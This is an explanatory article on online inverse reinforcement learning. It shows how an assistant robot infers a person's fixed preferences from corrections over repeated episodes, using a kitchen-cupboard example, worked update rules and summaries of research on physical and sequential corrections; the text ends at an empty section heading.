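# Learning a person's fixed preferences over repeated episodes with online inverse reinforcement learning

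## What does the assistant try to learn, and from what evidence?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person wants from what the person does, whereas in most machine learning a designer specifies the goal and the machine looks for behaviour that achieves it. Online IRL revises its estimate of the goal after every new observation, while the person and the machine are still working together. The simplest version assumes that the person's preferences never change, so all of the person's past behaviour is evidence about the same preferences.

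Suppose a person and a robot put clean dishes into a kitchen cupboard every evening. The person picks up a dish, the robot places it on a shelf, and the person moves it if the shelf is wrong. Nobody has told the robot where the dishes go. One evening it puts a blue bowl on the middle shelf, and the person moves the bowl to the bottom. The robot now has some evidence that blue dishes go on the bottom shelf, and it can try putting the next one there.

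The example comes from *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024), which simulates it. Each round of tidying starts with a random draw of objects from a larger store and an equal number of empty places. A place holds one object, placing an object always works, and the round ends when every object has a place. So an evening with twelve dishes gives the robot twelve judgments from the person, including each time the person leaves a dish where it is.

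### States, policies and rewards

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (which dish stands where, and which dish the person has just picked up), a set of actions (the places where the robot could put that dish), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Finally, the reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much the person values it. The environment is everything in the MDP except the reward function.

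A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward. An episode is one complete run of a task, such as one evening's tidying.

A reward function with a separate number for every state would be hopeless to learn. Twelve dishes fit into twelve places in 479,001,600 ways, and the robot will see almost none of them. The usual remedy is to describe states and actions by a short list of features, which are measurable properties that the person might care about, and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

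$$R(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of feature values when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and θ is the list of preference weights, one per feature. In the cupboard, one feature could record whether a dish stands with others of the same colour, and another whether the person can reach it without bending or stretching. A person with θ = (2, 1) cares about both features, but twice as much about colour. The robot knows the features and has to learn the two weights.

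Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a reward of this linear form. Their example was driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. They remarked that they could drive competently but had no confidence that they could write down the right weights, which is the practical reason for inferring θ. Somebody still has to choose the features first. If a robot's features cover only colour and reach, it cannot represent the preference of a person who sorts dishes by which grandmother gave them.

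### Running reinforcement learning backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from optimal behaviour. They considered the case where the observer knows the person's whole policy, and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the states the person passed through. In every case they found a problem they called degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that picks the one that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

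Abbeel and Ng loosened the assumption about the person, who in their version is trying to maximise a linear reward "without necessarily succeeding". They also aimed at something easier than θ. With a linear reward, the value of a policy π depends on the policy only through its feature expectations,

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\right],$$

which are the discounted amounts of each feature that the policy collects on average. The value is then just θ · μ(π). Suppose the robot finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the person's, $\mu_E$. If the weights have length at most 1, then

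$$|\theta\cdot\mu(\pi) - \theta\cdot\mu_E| \le \|\theta\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

The bound holds for every such θ, including the true one, which the robot still has not identified. For example, a person working alone might put nine of twelve dishes with others of the same colour and six within easy reach. Without discounting, a robot with the same counts earns the same total reward as the person, which is 24 if θ = (2, 1) and 21 if θ = (1, 2).

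The assistant learns θ because the guarantee holds only in the environment where the person gave the demonstration. Tomorrow there will be other dishes, and perhaps a new shelf, and the old counts may be out of reach or no longer the best available. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) argues that, in IRL generally, a robot that has not pinned down the reward function has no assurance of doing well, or safely, in other tasks. An assistant that comes back every evening can carry the weights over to each new environment.

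### Two players, one reward

The person in these formulations acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the human and the robot as two players in a game. Before play starts, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random, and θ stays the same throughout. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior, which gives the probability of each θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which θ determines.

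In the cooperative game, the robot's objective is always the human's reward, and its estimate of that reward improves with experience. A robot that watches someone go to the kettle every morning should learn that this person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Plain IRL can blur this distinction, but the shared reward makes it clear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior, which is the probability it gives to each possible θ after the evidence so far. The robot can therefore forget the individual evenings as long as it has kept the posterior up to date.

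The game also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human first makes two office items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who considers only the immediate value makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth 1.00. A robot that treats this as ordinary expert behaviour concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. If the human had made one of each and the robot had read that as near-indifference, the human would have lost 0.04 on the first two items and gained 3.2 on the robot's items.

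Newman and colleagues keep the shared reward but do not model the person as teaching the robot. Their simulated person acts on θ and the state of the cupboard and ignores what the robot has learned. A correction therefore means only that the person prefers the new place to the old one. Most practical methods use this simpler interpretation, though real people who notice that they are training something may well behave differently.

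### From reward to choice

People slip. If the robot assumed that every placement was optimal, one absent-minded evening could eliminate the true θ for good. What it needs is a choice model, an assumed link from reward to behaviour that leaves room for error. The common one makes better options exponentially more likely, and it bears the name of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann because the same formula appears in his statistical mechanics:

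$$P(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,a')\big)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all available options, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow their preferences. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come to pick the best option nearly every time.

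Suppose the person with θ = (2, 1) is deciding where to put the blue bowl. The other blue dishes are on the bottom shelf, and only the middle shelf is easy to reach.

| Shelf | With its own colour | Easy to reach | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | 2 | 66.5% | 95.0% |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 24.5% | 4.7% |
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | 0.2% |

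For β = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is 0.665. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 5 to all three rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each extra unit of reward multiplies an option's odds by $e^\beta$, so the model predicts small mistakes more often than large ones. A person who uses the worst shelf 9% of the time is rather careless, so a β nearer 3 seems more plausible for a familiar kitchen.

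The assistant can also use the formula to treat a correction as evidence about the weights. If the weights were swapped, θ = (1, 2), the bottom shelf would have a reward of 1 and, at β = 1, a probability of only 24.5%. A person is therefore 2.7 times as likely to move the bowl to the bottom shelf under the original weights as under the swapped ones.

Using a single placement's reward in the exponent is a simplification that works when placements do not interfere with each other. If a large pot on the middle shelf leaves no room for the plates, the exponent should contain the action's value, which is its reward now plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used a model of this kind in Bayesian IRL, which combines prior knowledge with the person's actions to give a probability distribution over reward functions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement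 Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential rule to entire sequences of decisions, using driving data that they described as noisy and imperfect.

The evidence the robot can use in the formula depends on how the person takes part. Abbeel and Ng assume full demonstrations, in which the person does the whole task while the robot watches. This is little help in a kitchen, because the person has already put the dishes away by the end of the demonstration. Newman and colleagues use corrections to one placement at a time. Amin and colleagues have the robot propose a complete policy for the task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal falls short of the best policy by more than a set tolerance. If the person doesn't step in, the robot can infer that its policy was good enough, but not which of the person's wishes it satisfied.

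### What "online" and "stationary" mean

A good deal of the theory on "online IRL" addresses a different problem. In the cupboard example, "online" means that the robot revises its estimate of θ after each choice the person makes. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, use the word for a learner that has a fixed batch of previously collected expert trajectories and explores an unknown environment to learn its transition probabilities. This learner keeps collecting data about the environment but gets no new data from the expert.

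*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) studies an intermediate case. Its online learner also explores an unknown environment, but at each state it reaches, the expert either gives the action they would take or says whether they might choose the learner's own action. This feedback is close to a correction, but the learner explores to map the whole set of reward functions that fit the expert, and does not try to help anyone while doing so. The number of episodes required for the paper's guarantee grows with the number of states and actions. Part of that effort goes into learning the transitions, which the cupboard robot knows from the start, so these figures don't measure how many corrections a household would have to make.

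A preference is stationary if θ stays the same across all episodes. A policy is stationary if the person chooses among the options with the same probabilities whenever the same state comes up. The person's actions can still vary. For example, when the bottom shelf is full, the person puts the blue bowl elsewhere, though neither θ nor the policy has changed.

A person's policy can change over time even when their preferences stay fixed. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models someone who is still finding out what they like. The person chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which pays out at random from its own fixed distribution. The person does not know these distributions at first and learns about them only from the payoffs. The robot sees the choices but not the payoffs. For example, someone who has just moved into a new flat might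 keep the mugs on the top shelf for a week, get tired of stretching, and move them down, even though what they value has not changed. A robot using the Boltzmann formula would take the first week as evidence that the person likes having the mugs up high, because the formula assumes that the person already knows what each option is worth.

In most of these methods, the assumption of fixed preferences means that both the weights θ and the link between θ and behaviour stay the same. Chan and colleagues describe this combination, in which people choose nearly optimally in pursuit of stationary preferences, as the fundamental assumption behind learning preferences from behaviour.

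### Why repetition matters

Suppose that on Monday every blue dish is heavy stoneware and every white dish is light plastic, and the person puts all the blue ones at the bottom. The person may be putting weight on colour, on keeping heavy things low, or on some mixture, and a robot couldn't tell which from Monday's evidence alone. On Tuesday there is a blue plastic cup. If the person moves it down to the bottom shelf, the explanation by heaviness becomes much less probable. It remains possible because, under the Boltzmann model, the move could have been a slip, but a few more evenings of the same kind would effectively rule it out.

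Amin and colleagues formalize this idea. They define a task as an environment together with a task reward, which represents a goal specific to that task and is known to the robot. The person's full reward in each task is the task reward plus θ, which stays the same across tasks. In their example, a car receives the task reward for completing a parallel park, while θ represents the driver's lasting preference not to box in the neighbours. They show that no single task can identify θ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch likewise find that one environment is not enough to determine the reward, even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. For a class of noisy policies, they show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can help.

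To keep learning about θ, the robot needs the dishes to vary between evenings. If Tuesday's dishes were the same as Monday's, it would learn almost nothing new, though it would hardly need to, since it could copy Monday's arrangement and the person would be content. With an unfamiliar load, the robot is more likely to make an error, and the person's correction can give it information about a weight that earlier evenings left uncertain.

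## How does one correction change the estimate?

Before the person moves a dish, the robot's current weights and the choice model give every shelf a probability. If the person chooses a shelf with a low probability, the weights were probably off. The usual online update shifts the weights to make the person's choice more probable.

### The likelihood step

Let $a^*$ be the option the person chose. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of its probability is

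$$L(\theta) = \beta\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,a^*) - \log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,a')\big).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the fraction into a difference, which is easier to differentiate. The derivative of the first term is β times the features of the chosen option. The derivative of the second is β times the average features of all the options, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Together they give the gradient, which points in the direction in which $L$ rises fastest:

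$$\nabla L(\theta) = \beta\Big(\phi(s,a^*) - \sum_{a'}P(a'\mid s,\theta)\,\phi(s,a')\Big)$$

This is β times the difference between the features of the person's choice and the features the robot expected. The robot then takes one step in that direction,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where the step size α sets how far it moves. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, take one such step after each observed action and then discard the observation. The memory this needs does not grow with the number of evenings.

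Suppose a cup has one weight per shelf: 0.2 for the top, 0.5 for the middle and 0.1 for the bottom. These could be arbitrary starting values or a guess from a model trained on other people. The robot puts the cup on the middle shelf, and the person moves it to the top. With β = 1, the three exponentials are 1.22, 1.65 and 1.11, so the robot had assigned probabilities of 30.7% to the top shelf, 41.5% to the middle and 27.8% to the bottom. With a step size of 1, the weight for the top rises by 1 − 0.307 = 0.693, and each of the other two weights falls by its shelf's probability. The new weights are about 0.89, 0.09 and −0.18.

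The robot now gives the top shelf a probability of 56%. If the cup ends up there again the next evening, the weight for the top shelf rises by only 0.44, because the robot gave that outcome a higher probability than it did the first time.

### The simpler rule

A cruder update leaves out the probabilities. It subtracts the features of the robot's choice $a_R$ and adds those of the person's:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\big(\phi(s,a^*) - \phi(s,a_R)\big)$$

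The rule is related to the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that changes its weights only after an error. For the cup, the rule adds 1 to the weight for the top shelf and subtracts 1 from the weight for the middle.

| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the correction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Change, likelihood step | +0.69 | −0.41 | −0.28 |
| Weight after the likelihood step | 0.89 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
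| Change, simple rule | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight after the simple rule | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Either way, the robot will put the cup on the top shelf next time. If the top shelf is full, the robot's second choice is still the middle after the likelihood step, but it is the bottom after the simple rule. The person hasn't directly compared the middle with the bottom, so there is little evidence for either second choice.

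The two results differ because the likelihood step compares the person's choice with all three shelves, weighted by their probabilities, whereas the simple rule compares it only with the robot's favourite. The simple rule is a limiting case of the likelihood step. If β grows while α shrinks so that their product stays at 1, the favourite's predicted probability approaches 1 and the expected features approach those of the robot's choice. The simple rule therefore updates the estimate as if the robot had been certain of its choice.

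The rules also differ when the person leaves the cup alone. In the simple rule, the two feature lists are then identical and cancel, so nothing changes. The likelihood step counts the accepted placement as a choice and raises its weight a little. In an evening with twelve dishes and two corrections, the likelihood step therefore makes twelve updates and the simple rule makes two. The value of the other ten depends on whether the person was looking. The simple rule is more practical in that it needs neither β nor a sum over all the options. This matters a great deal when the options are the possible movements of a robot arm, which nobody can list.

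### How large a step?

At a step size of 0.1, the likelihood step changes the cup's weights only to 0.27, 0.46 and 0.07. The robot would choose the middle shelf again, and the person would have to correct it three times before it switched to the top, compared with two times under the simple rule.

A step size of 1 fixes the problem after one correction, but it also makes the robot learn just as quickly from the person's mistakes. Suppose the next evening the person absent-mindedly moves the cup from the top shelf to the bottom. Both rules then make the robot rank the bottom shelf highest if the step size is 1, but neither does if it is 0.1 and the starting weights are the same.

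When the preference is stationary, the robot can start with large steps and shrink them as evidence accumulates, so that errors in later corrections average out. If θ could drift, the steps would eventually become too small for the robot to follow it. Under the simple rule, if all the weights start at zero, the step size scales them all equally and has no effect on what the robot chooses. If they don't start at zero, the step size determines how many corrections it takes to overrule the starting weights.

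### From the cup to the bowl

So far, each weight has belonged to one object on one shelf, so twelve dishes and three shelves give 36 weights. When the robot places the cup, the bowl's features are zero for all three options, so the bowl's entries in the gradient are also zero under either rule. However many times the person corrects the cup, the estimates of the bowl's weights don't change.

When objects share features, correcting one object also changes the estimate for others. Suppose the cup and the bowl are both blue, and the robot also has a weight for "blue on the top shelf", another for "blue on the middle shelf" and so on, all starting at zero. A placement's reward is now the sum of its object weight and its colour weight. The cup's initial probabilities are the same as before, so after the correction the likelihood step adds 0.69, −0.41 and −0.28 to both the cup's own weights and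 the weights for blue. If the bowl's own weights are all zero, its probability of going on the top shelf rises from 33% to 59%, although nobody has moved it. A white plate's probabilities do not change.

The robot's guess about the bowl may be wrong, because the person could have moved the cup for reasons unrelated to its colour. If they now move the bowl to the bottom, the robot lowers its weight for blue on top and leaves the cup's own weights unchanged. As with the blue stoneware, the update can identify the feature responsible only when the dishes vary.

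### When a choice has consequences later

Placing one dish can affect where the others fit, and an update that ignores this can go in the wrong direction. Suppose the robot puts a large pot on the middle shelf, which is easy to reach, and the person moves it to the bottom. An update based only on the pot would subtract 1 from the weight for easy reach, as if the person cared less about reach than previously estimated. But the person moved the pot to make room for four plates on the middle shelf. Over the whole evening, the person's arrangement has four dishes within easy reach and the robot's has one, so the weight should go up by 3.

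To get this right, the exponent in the choice model must contain each option's value, known as its Q-value, instead of its immediate reward alone. The gradient keeps its form:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \beta\Big(\nabla Q(s,a^*) - \sum_{a'}P(a'\mid s,\theta)\,\nabla Q(s,a')\Big)$$

For a linear reward, $\nabla Q(s,a)$ is the discounted amount of each feature that the person would collect on average by taking action $a$ and then behaving optimally. In the pot example, without discounting, the amount for easy reach is 4 with the pot on the bottom shelf and 1 with it on the middle shelf.

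The difficulty is that optimal behaviour itself depends on θ. A small change in the weights can make a different plan the best one, and at that point $\nabla Q$ jumps. The mathematical cause is the maximum in the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the value of its best action. Li and Burdick replace the maximum with a smooth function. One of their two versions is

$$\max(q_1,\dots,q_n) \approx \frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(k\,q_i).$$

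For the values 2, 1 and 0, this gives 2.41 at k = 1 and 2.02 at k = 3. Li and Burdick prove that the error shrinks as k grows. With the smooth version, they can differentiate the Bellman equation directly:

$$\nabla Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[\nabla r(s') + \gamma\,\nabla V(s')\big], \qquad \nabla V(s) = \sum_a w(s,a)\,\nabla Q(s,a)$$

Here $r(s')$ is the reward for reaching state $s'$, $V$ is the value of a state, and the weights $w(s,a)$ are Boltzmann probabilities with k in place of β. The algorithm computes the values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until they converge. It then computes the gradients in the same way, which is called "Bellman gradient iteration", and takes one step in θ. It repeats this whole process after every observation, so it needs little memory but a fair amount of computation per step.

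Delayed consequences also make the log-likelihood harder to maximise. When only the immediate reward matters and it is linear in θ, the log-likelihood has no separate local peaks, so an uphill search cannot end on a lower one. With Q-values, the search can end on a lower peak. Li and Burdick prove only that the method converges to the neighbourhood of a local optimum, and they run it from many random starting points at once, keeping the estimate with the highest likelihood.

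Their experiments were all simulations. In one, agents moved to the exit of a 10 × 10 grid. The learner had 30 random starts and a step size of 0.00001 for the linear reward. The correlation between the estimated and the true reward rose over a run of 150,000 state-action pairs. Collecting that many observations at twelve dishes an evening would take 34 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since a step across a grid is a smaller event than a decision about a dish, and the learner started from random weights. Still, the experiment shows that the update can work with very long records, while a household needs it to work with far fewer observations. In a second simulation, a cleaning robot observed 5,000 movements of a person at home to learn which areas they used most. It then used less energy than a robot that cleaned uniformly, provided its reward model was a small neural network.

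Related work in control engineering addresses the opposite problem, too little data. In *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data*, Self, Mahmud and colleagues (2020) estimate an agent's reward while it steers a system towards a target. Once the system reaches the target, the agent has almost nothing left to do, so new observations carry almost no information and the reward estimate may never converge. Self and colleagues therefore learn the agent's control rule, which maps states to actions, and use it to generate data for states the agent never visited. These artificial data are only as good as the learned rule, and the theory assumes that the agent acts optimally. A cupboard robot in a settled household would similarly receive few informative corrections.

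### Learning from a push

People also correct robots with their hands. If a robot arm is carrying coffee too high above the table, the natural reaction is to push it down. The standard controller for such arms, impedance control, makes the arm behave like a damped spring. The arm gives way under the push but returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the push as evidence about θ. In its full model, θ is a hidden part of the state, and the robot should choose its movements while keeping a probability for every possible θ. Solving that problem exactly is far too slow for an arm that must react while someone is holding it, so the paper simplifies it in several steps.

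The method first separates learning from acting. The robot plans as though it will know θ at the next moment, so it never moves just to gather information. It also keeps only the single most probable θ and discards the information about uncertainty in the full posterior. Finally, it reasons about whole trajectories. A push lasts an instant and affects one point of the path, so the robot smoothly bends the neighbouring part of its planned trajectory $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push. The result, $\xi_H$, is its guess at the path the person would have preferred.

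With Φ(ξ) for the total of each feature along a trajectory, the choice model becomes

$$P(\xi_H\mid\xi_R,\theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda\|\xi_H-\xi_R\|^2\big)}{\int\exp\big(\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi) - \lambda\|\xi-\xi_R\|^2\big)\,d\xi}.$$

The term with λ represents the person's effort, since larger changes to the path take more pushing. The integral runs over every possible trajectory and can't be computed in real time. Losey and colleagues approximate it using only the region around the robot's plan, which reduces the denominator to roughly $\exp(\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_R))$. The part of the log-likelihood that depends on θ is then $\theta\cdot(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R))$.

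On its own, this expression has no maximum, because larger weights always increase it. Losey and colleagues therefore add a bell-shaped prior with variance α around the starting estimate $\theta_0$. The most probable θ after a series of corrections is

$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\sum_i\big(\Phi(\xi_H^i)-\Phi(\xi_R^i)\big).$$

This is the simple rule applied to trajectories instead of shelves. In this derivation, the step size α is the variance of the prior, so the steps should be small when there is good reason to trust the starting weights. Losey and colleagues point out that the same update appears in earlier work on coactive learning, in which a person repeatedly improves on a machine's proposals. That work also includes guarantees about regret.

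The approximation assumes that the robot's plan is close to the best trajectory for whichever θ is being considered, but the plan is best only for the robot's current estimate of θ. The approximation therefore probably works better when the error in that estimate is small. In a simulation simple enough for a fuller solution, which kept probabilities for two possible values of θ, the approximate learner did slightly worse than the fuller one. Both did much better than impedance control.

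Learning θ also has an advantage over just adopting the bent path. In another simulation, the arm carried coffee over a laptop and the person wanted it to go around. A robot that bent its path after each push needed more corrections and more effort from the person than one that updated θ and replanned the whole route. The learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections because, as with the blue bowl, a weight for distance from obstacles also applies to the parts of the path the person has not yet corrected.

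The experiments are older than the paper, as Losey and colleagues had published parts of this work in 2017 and 2018. In one study, ten people worked with a seven-jointed arm on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower and steering it around a laptop. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less interaction time than a robot under impedance control, and it stayed closer to the desired behaviour. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the impedance-controlled robot, but they did not find it any more predictable. One person said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

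### One feature at a time

A person who pushes a seven-joint arm to lower a cup may also tilt the cup by accident, and the update will then change the weight for tilt as well. Losey and colleagues tried a variant that assumes each correction concerns a single feature. The robot compares the changes in all features on a common scale and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. If a push changes height by 0.4 and tilt by 0.2 on that scale, the robot updates the weight for height and ignores the tilt.

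In simulation, the variant made no difference with a person who corrected perfectly. With a person whose corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, it reduced the average number of time steps on which the robot needed correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

Twelve people then tried both versions on the real arm, with mixed results. When two weights were wrong at the start, updating one at a time led to more accurate final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time protected the correct weight for tilt but learned the height weight less well. Across both tasks, the one-at-a-time version changed weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt they had less to undo. How long and how hard they pushed did not differ significantly between the versions.

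These studies are good evidence that the update runs in real time and that people can use it, but weaker evidence that it can learn a person's own preferences. The researchers chose θ themselves and showed participants the path to teach, because they had no other way of knowing whether the robot had learned correctly. The tasks also involved only two or three features, all easy for a person to understand. Someone with an unspoken preference among dozens of features may correct the robot less consistently.

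### Corrections that belong together

All the updates so far treat each correction as separate evidence, but a person sometimes needs several moves to express one preference. Suppose the robot has put the cup on the middle shelf and the bowl on the bottom, and the person wants to swap them. Each shelf holds only one object, so the person temporarily moves the cup to the top shelf, then moves the bowl to the middle and the cup to the bottom. After the first move, the robot concludes that the cup belongs on the top shelf, which the person never wanted.

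With object-and-shelf weights, the simple rule eventually undoes the detour's effect, because the first move adds 1 to the cup's weight for the top and the last move subtracts it. The likelihood step undoes the effect only partly. If the cup's weights all start at zero, and α and β are both 1, the detour leaves them at 0.09 for the top, −0.55 for the middle and 0.45 for the bottom. Moving the cup directly to the bottom would have given −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67. Under either rule, a robot that acts between the moves can make new mistakes based on the temporary estimate.

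Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, using two robot arms that carry a full grocery bag. The arms are heading for the wrong end of the table, and the person can push only one of them at a time. The first push moves that arm towards the right place but squeezes or stretches the bag, and the next push restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push on its own will infer that the person doesn't care about the bag.

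Their method gives a score to the whole sequence of K corrections. If $\xi_i$ is the trajectory after the i-th correction and $u_i$ is the force of that correction, the score under θ is

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\rho^{K-i}\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_i) - \kappa\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|u_i\|^2,$$

where ρ gives earlier trajectories less importance and κ sets the cost of effort. The likelihood of the sequence is approximately $\exp(D(\theta)-D^*(\theta))$, where $D^*(\theta)$ is the highest score that any K corrections could have achieved under the same θ.

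The likelihood of a θ depends on how far the person's pushes score below $D^*$ under that θ. For example, the pushes might score 6 under a θ that values both the right destination and an intact bag, where the best possible score is 7. Under a θ that values only the destination, the same pushes might score 8, but the best possible score is 12, because the person could have skipped the work of restoring the bag. The likelihoods are then $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-4}$, so the first θ is about 20 times as likely. Squeezing the bag for a moment barely lowers the likelihood of the first θ, because the person could not have avoided it.

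In the experiment, nine people corrected the arms over five episodes each, and the robot had to identify the right θ among three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of corrections, 53% when it compared only the final trajectory with the original one, and 31% when it treated the corrections as independent. The independent interpretation therefore did no better than guessing, which would have succeeded 33% of the time. This task was hard for it because no single push could express what the person wanted. In a simpler simulation with one robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the whole sequence.

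Finding $D^*$ means searching over both the timing and the force of every correction, which takes too long to do during the task. Li and colleagues therefore compute it beforehand for a limited set of candidate θs. Their method can only choose among these candidates, whereas Losey's update can move θ anywhere, one quick step at a time.

### Before and after the person steps in

Later work has tried to learn more from each intervention. In Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, a simulated car displays its predicted path, and the person takes over if the path leads to trouble. The learner assumes that the person would prefer the same corrective action in each of the next few predicted states, so a single intervention provides several comparisons. Performance improved as the learner applied the correction up to four steps ahead, but eventually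 declined beyond that because the original action no longer suited the later states. With a human supervisor and 10,000 steps of training, the car completed 76% of test drives, against 46% for the best competing method. The method trains a policy directly and never estimates θ, so it avoids planning under a changing reward but produces no weights to carry over to a different task. Cai and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

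The timing of a correction may also be informative. If someone watches the robot carry a cup towards the middle shelf for two seconds and then grabs it, the first second was presumably more acceptable than the last. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) apply this idea to 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm during pick-and-place tasks, turning them into comparisons between moments. For one set of comparisons, they assume that the value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person steps in. For another, they assume that the corrected movement is better than the one it replaced, as is standard in most earlier methods.

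Comparisons from before the intervention were better for predicting when a person would step in, and those from after it were particularly good for working out where the object was supposed to go. Using both kinds together worked well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

The study also gives a reason to doubt the linear reward. Wang and Fitzgerald compared a weighted sum of features with a small neural network given the same features. They measured how far the inferred distribution over goals was from the target, with zero meaning a perfect match. Using moment-by-moment comparisons from after the intervention, the weighted sum scored 1.57 and the network scored 0.07. The gradient step still works with a network, because the derivative of the network's output replaces the feature list, but the log-likelihood may then have many local peaks even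 when nothing has delayed consequences. The features described the arm's motion and progress, so the result may not carry over to preferences about where dishes go. Wang and Fitzgerald also trained the models on data already collected from many people, and have not yet used the learned values to change a robot's behaviour while someone is correcting it.

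## What does a start trained on other people add?

The cup in the last section began with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, which could have been arbitrary. With arbitrary weights, the person has to correct most of the dishes before the robot is useful. How other people have filled cupboards is evidence about what the next person will want. A bootstrapped start uses this evidence by taking the initial estimate of θ from a model trained on many other people's behaviour.

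"Bootstrapping" has two other meanings in this literature. Bootstrap resampling re-estimates a quantity on random redraws of the same data to see how much the estimate varies. In value learning, bootstrapping means updating the estimated value of one state using the estimated value of the next, without waiting for the rewards that follow.

### A large model sets up a small one

In BLR-HAC (Bootstrapped Logistic Regression for Human-Agent Collaboration), Newman and colleagues use a large neural network trained on many people to set the starting weights of a small linear model, which does the learning from then on. The large network can make good guesses about a stranger, but retraining it during an interaction takes a lot of computation. The linear model handles the updates because it learns from a correction almost instantly, though it has too little capacity to learn the habits of so many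 people itself.

The large network is a transformer, a type of network that is good at processing sequences. It reads up to 50 past steps of one person's tidying, including the state of the cupboard, the dishes the person picked up and the places where they wanted them. Its output is a matrix with a row for each dish and a column for each place, so 25 dishes and 25 places give 625 weights. The weights in a dish's row determine how probable each place is, by the same exponential rule as before with β = 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one placement is

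$$-\log q(l^*\mid o,h),$$

where $q(l^*\mid o,h)$ is the probability of the place the person wanted, $l^*$, given the dish $o$ and the history $h$. Suppose the transformer outputs the old weights for the cup and this person wants it on the top shelf. That shelf again has a probability of 30.7%, so the loss is 1.18. If the transformer had given the top shelf a weight of 2, the probability would have been 73% and the loss 0.32. The error changes the transformer's own parameters, so that it produces a better matrix the next time somebody behaves in a similar way.

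The training data contain people's placements but not their true θ. The history matters because two people will put the same cup in different places, and the cup alone doesn't identify the person. If people in the training data who kept cups at the bottom usually kept bowls there too, the transformer can give the bowl a high weight for the bottom shelf after seeing only where this person puts the cup.

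In the second stage, the small model takes over the matrix and updates it with the simple rule from the last section. Each correction changes only two of the 625 weights, so correcting the cup no longer changes the weights for the bowl. Only the transformer could apply a correction for one blue dish to another, because the online rule doesn't represent color.

### How good are the first guesses?

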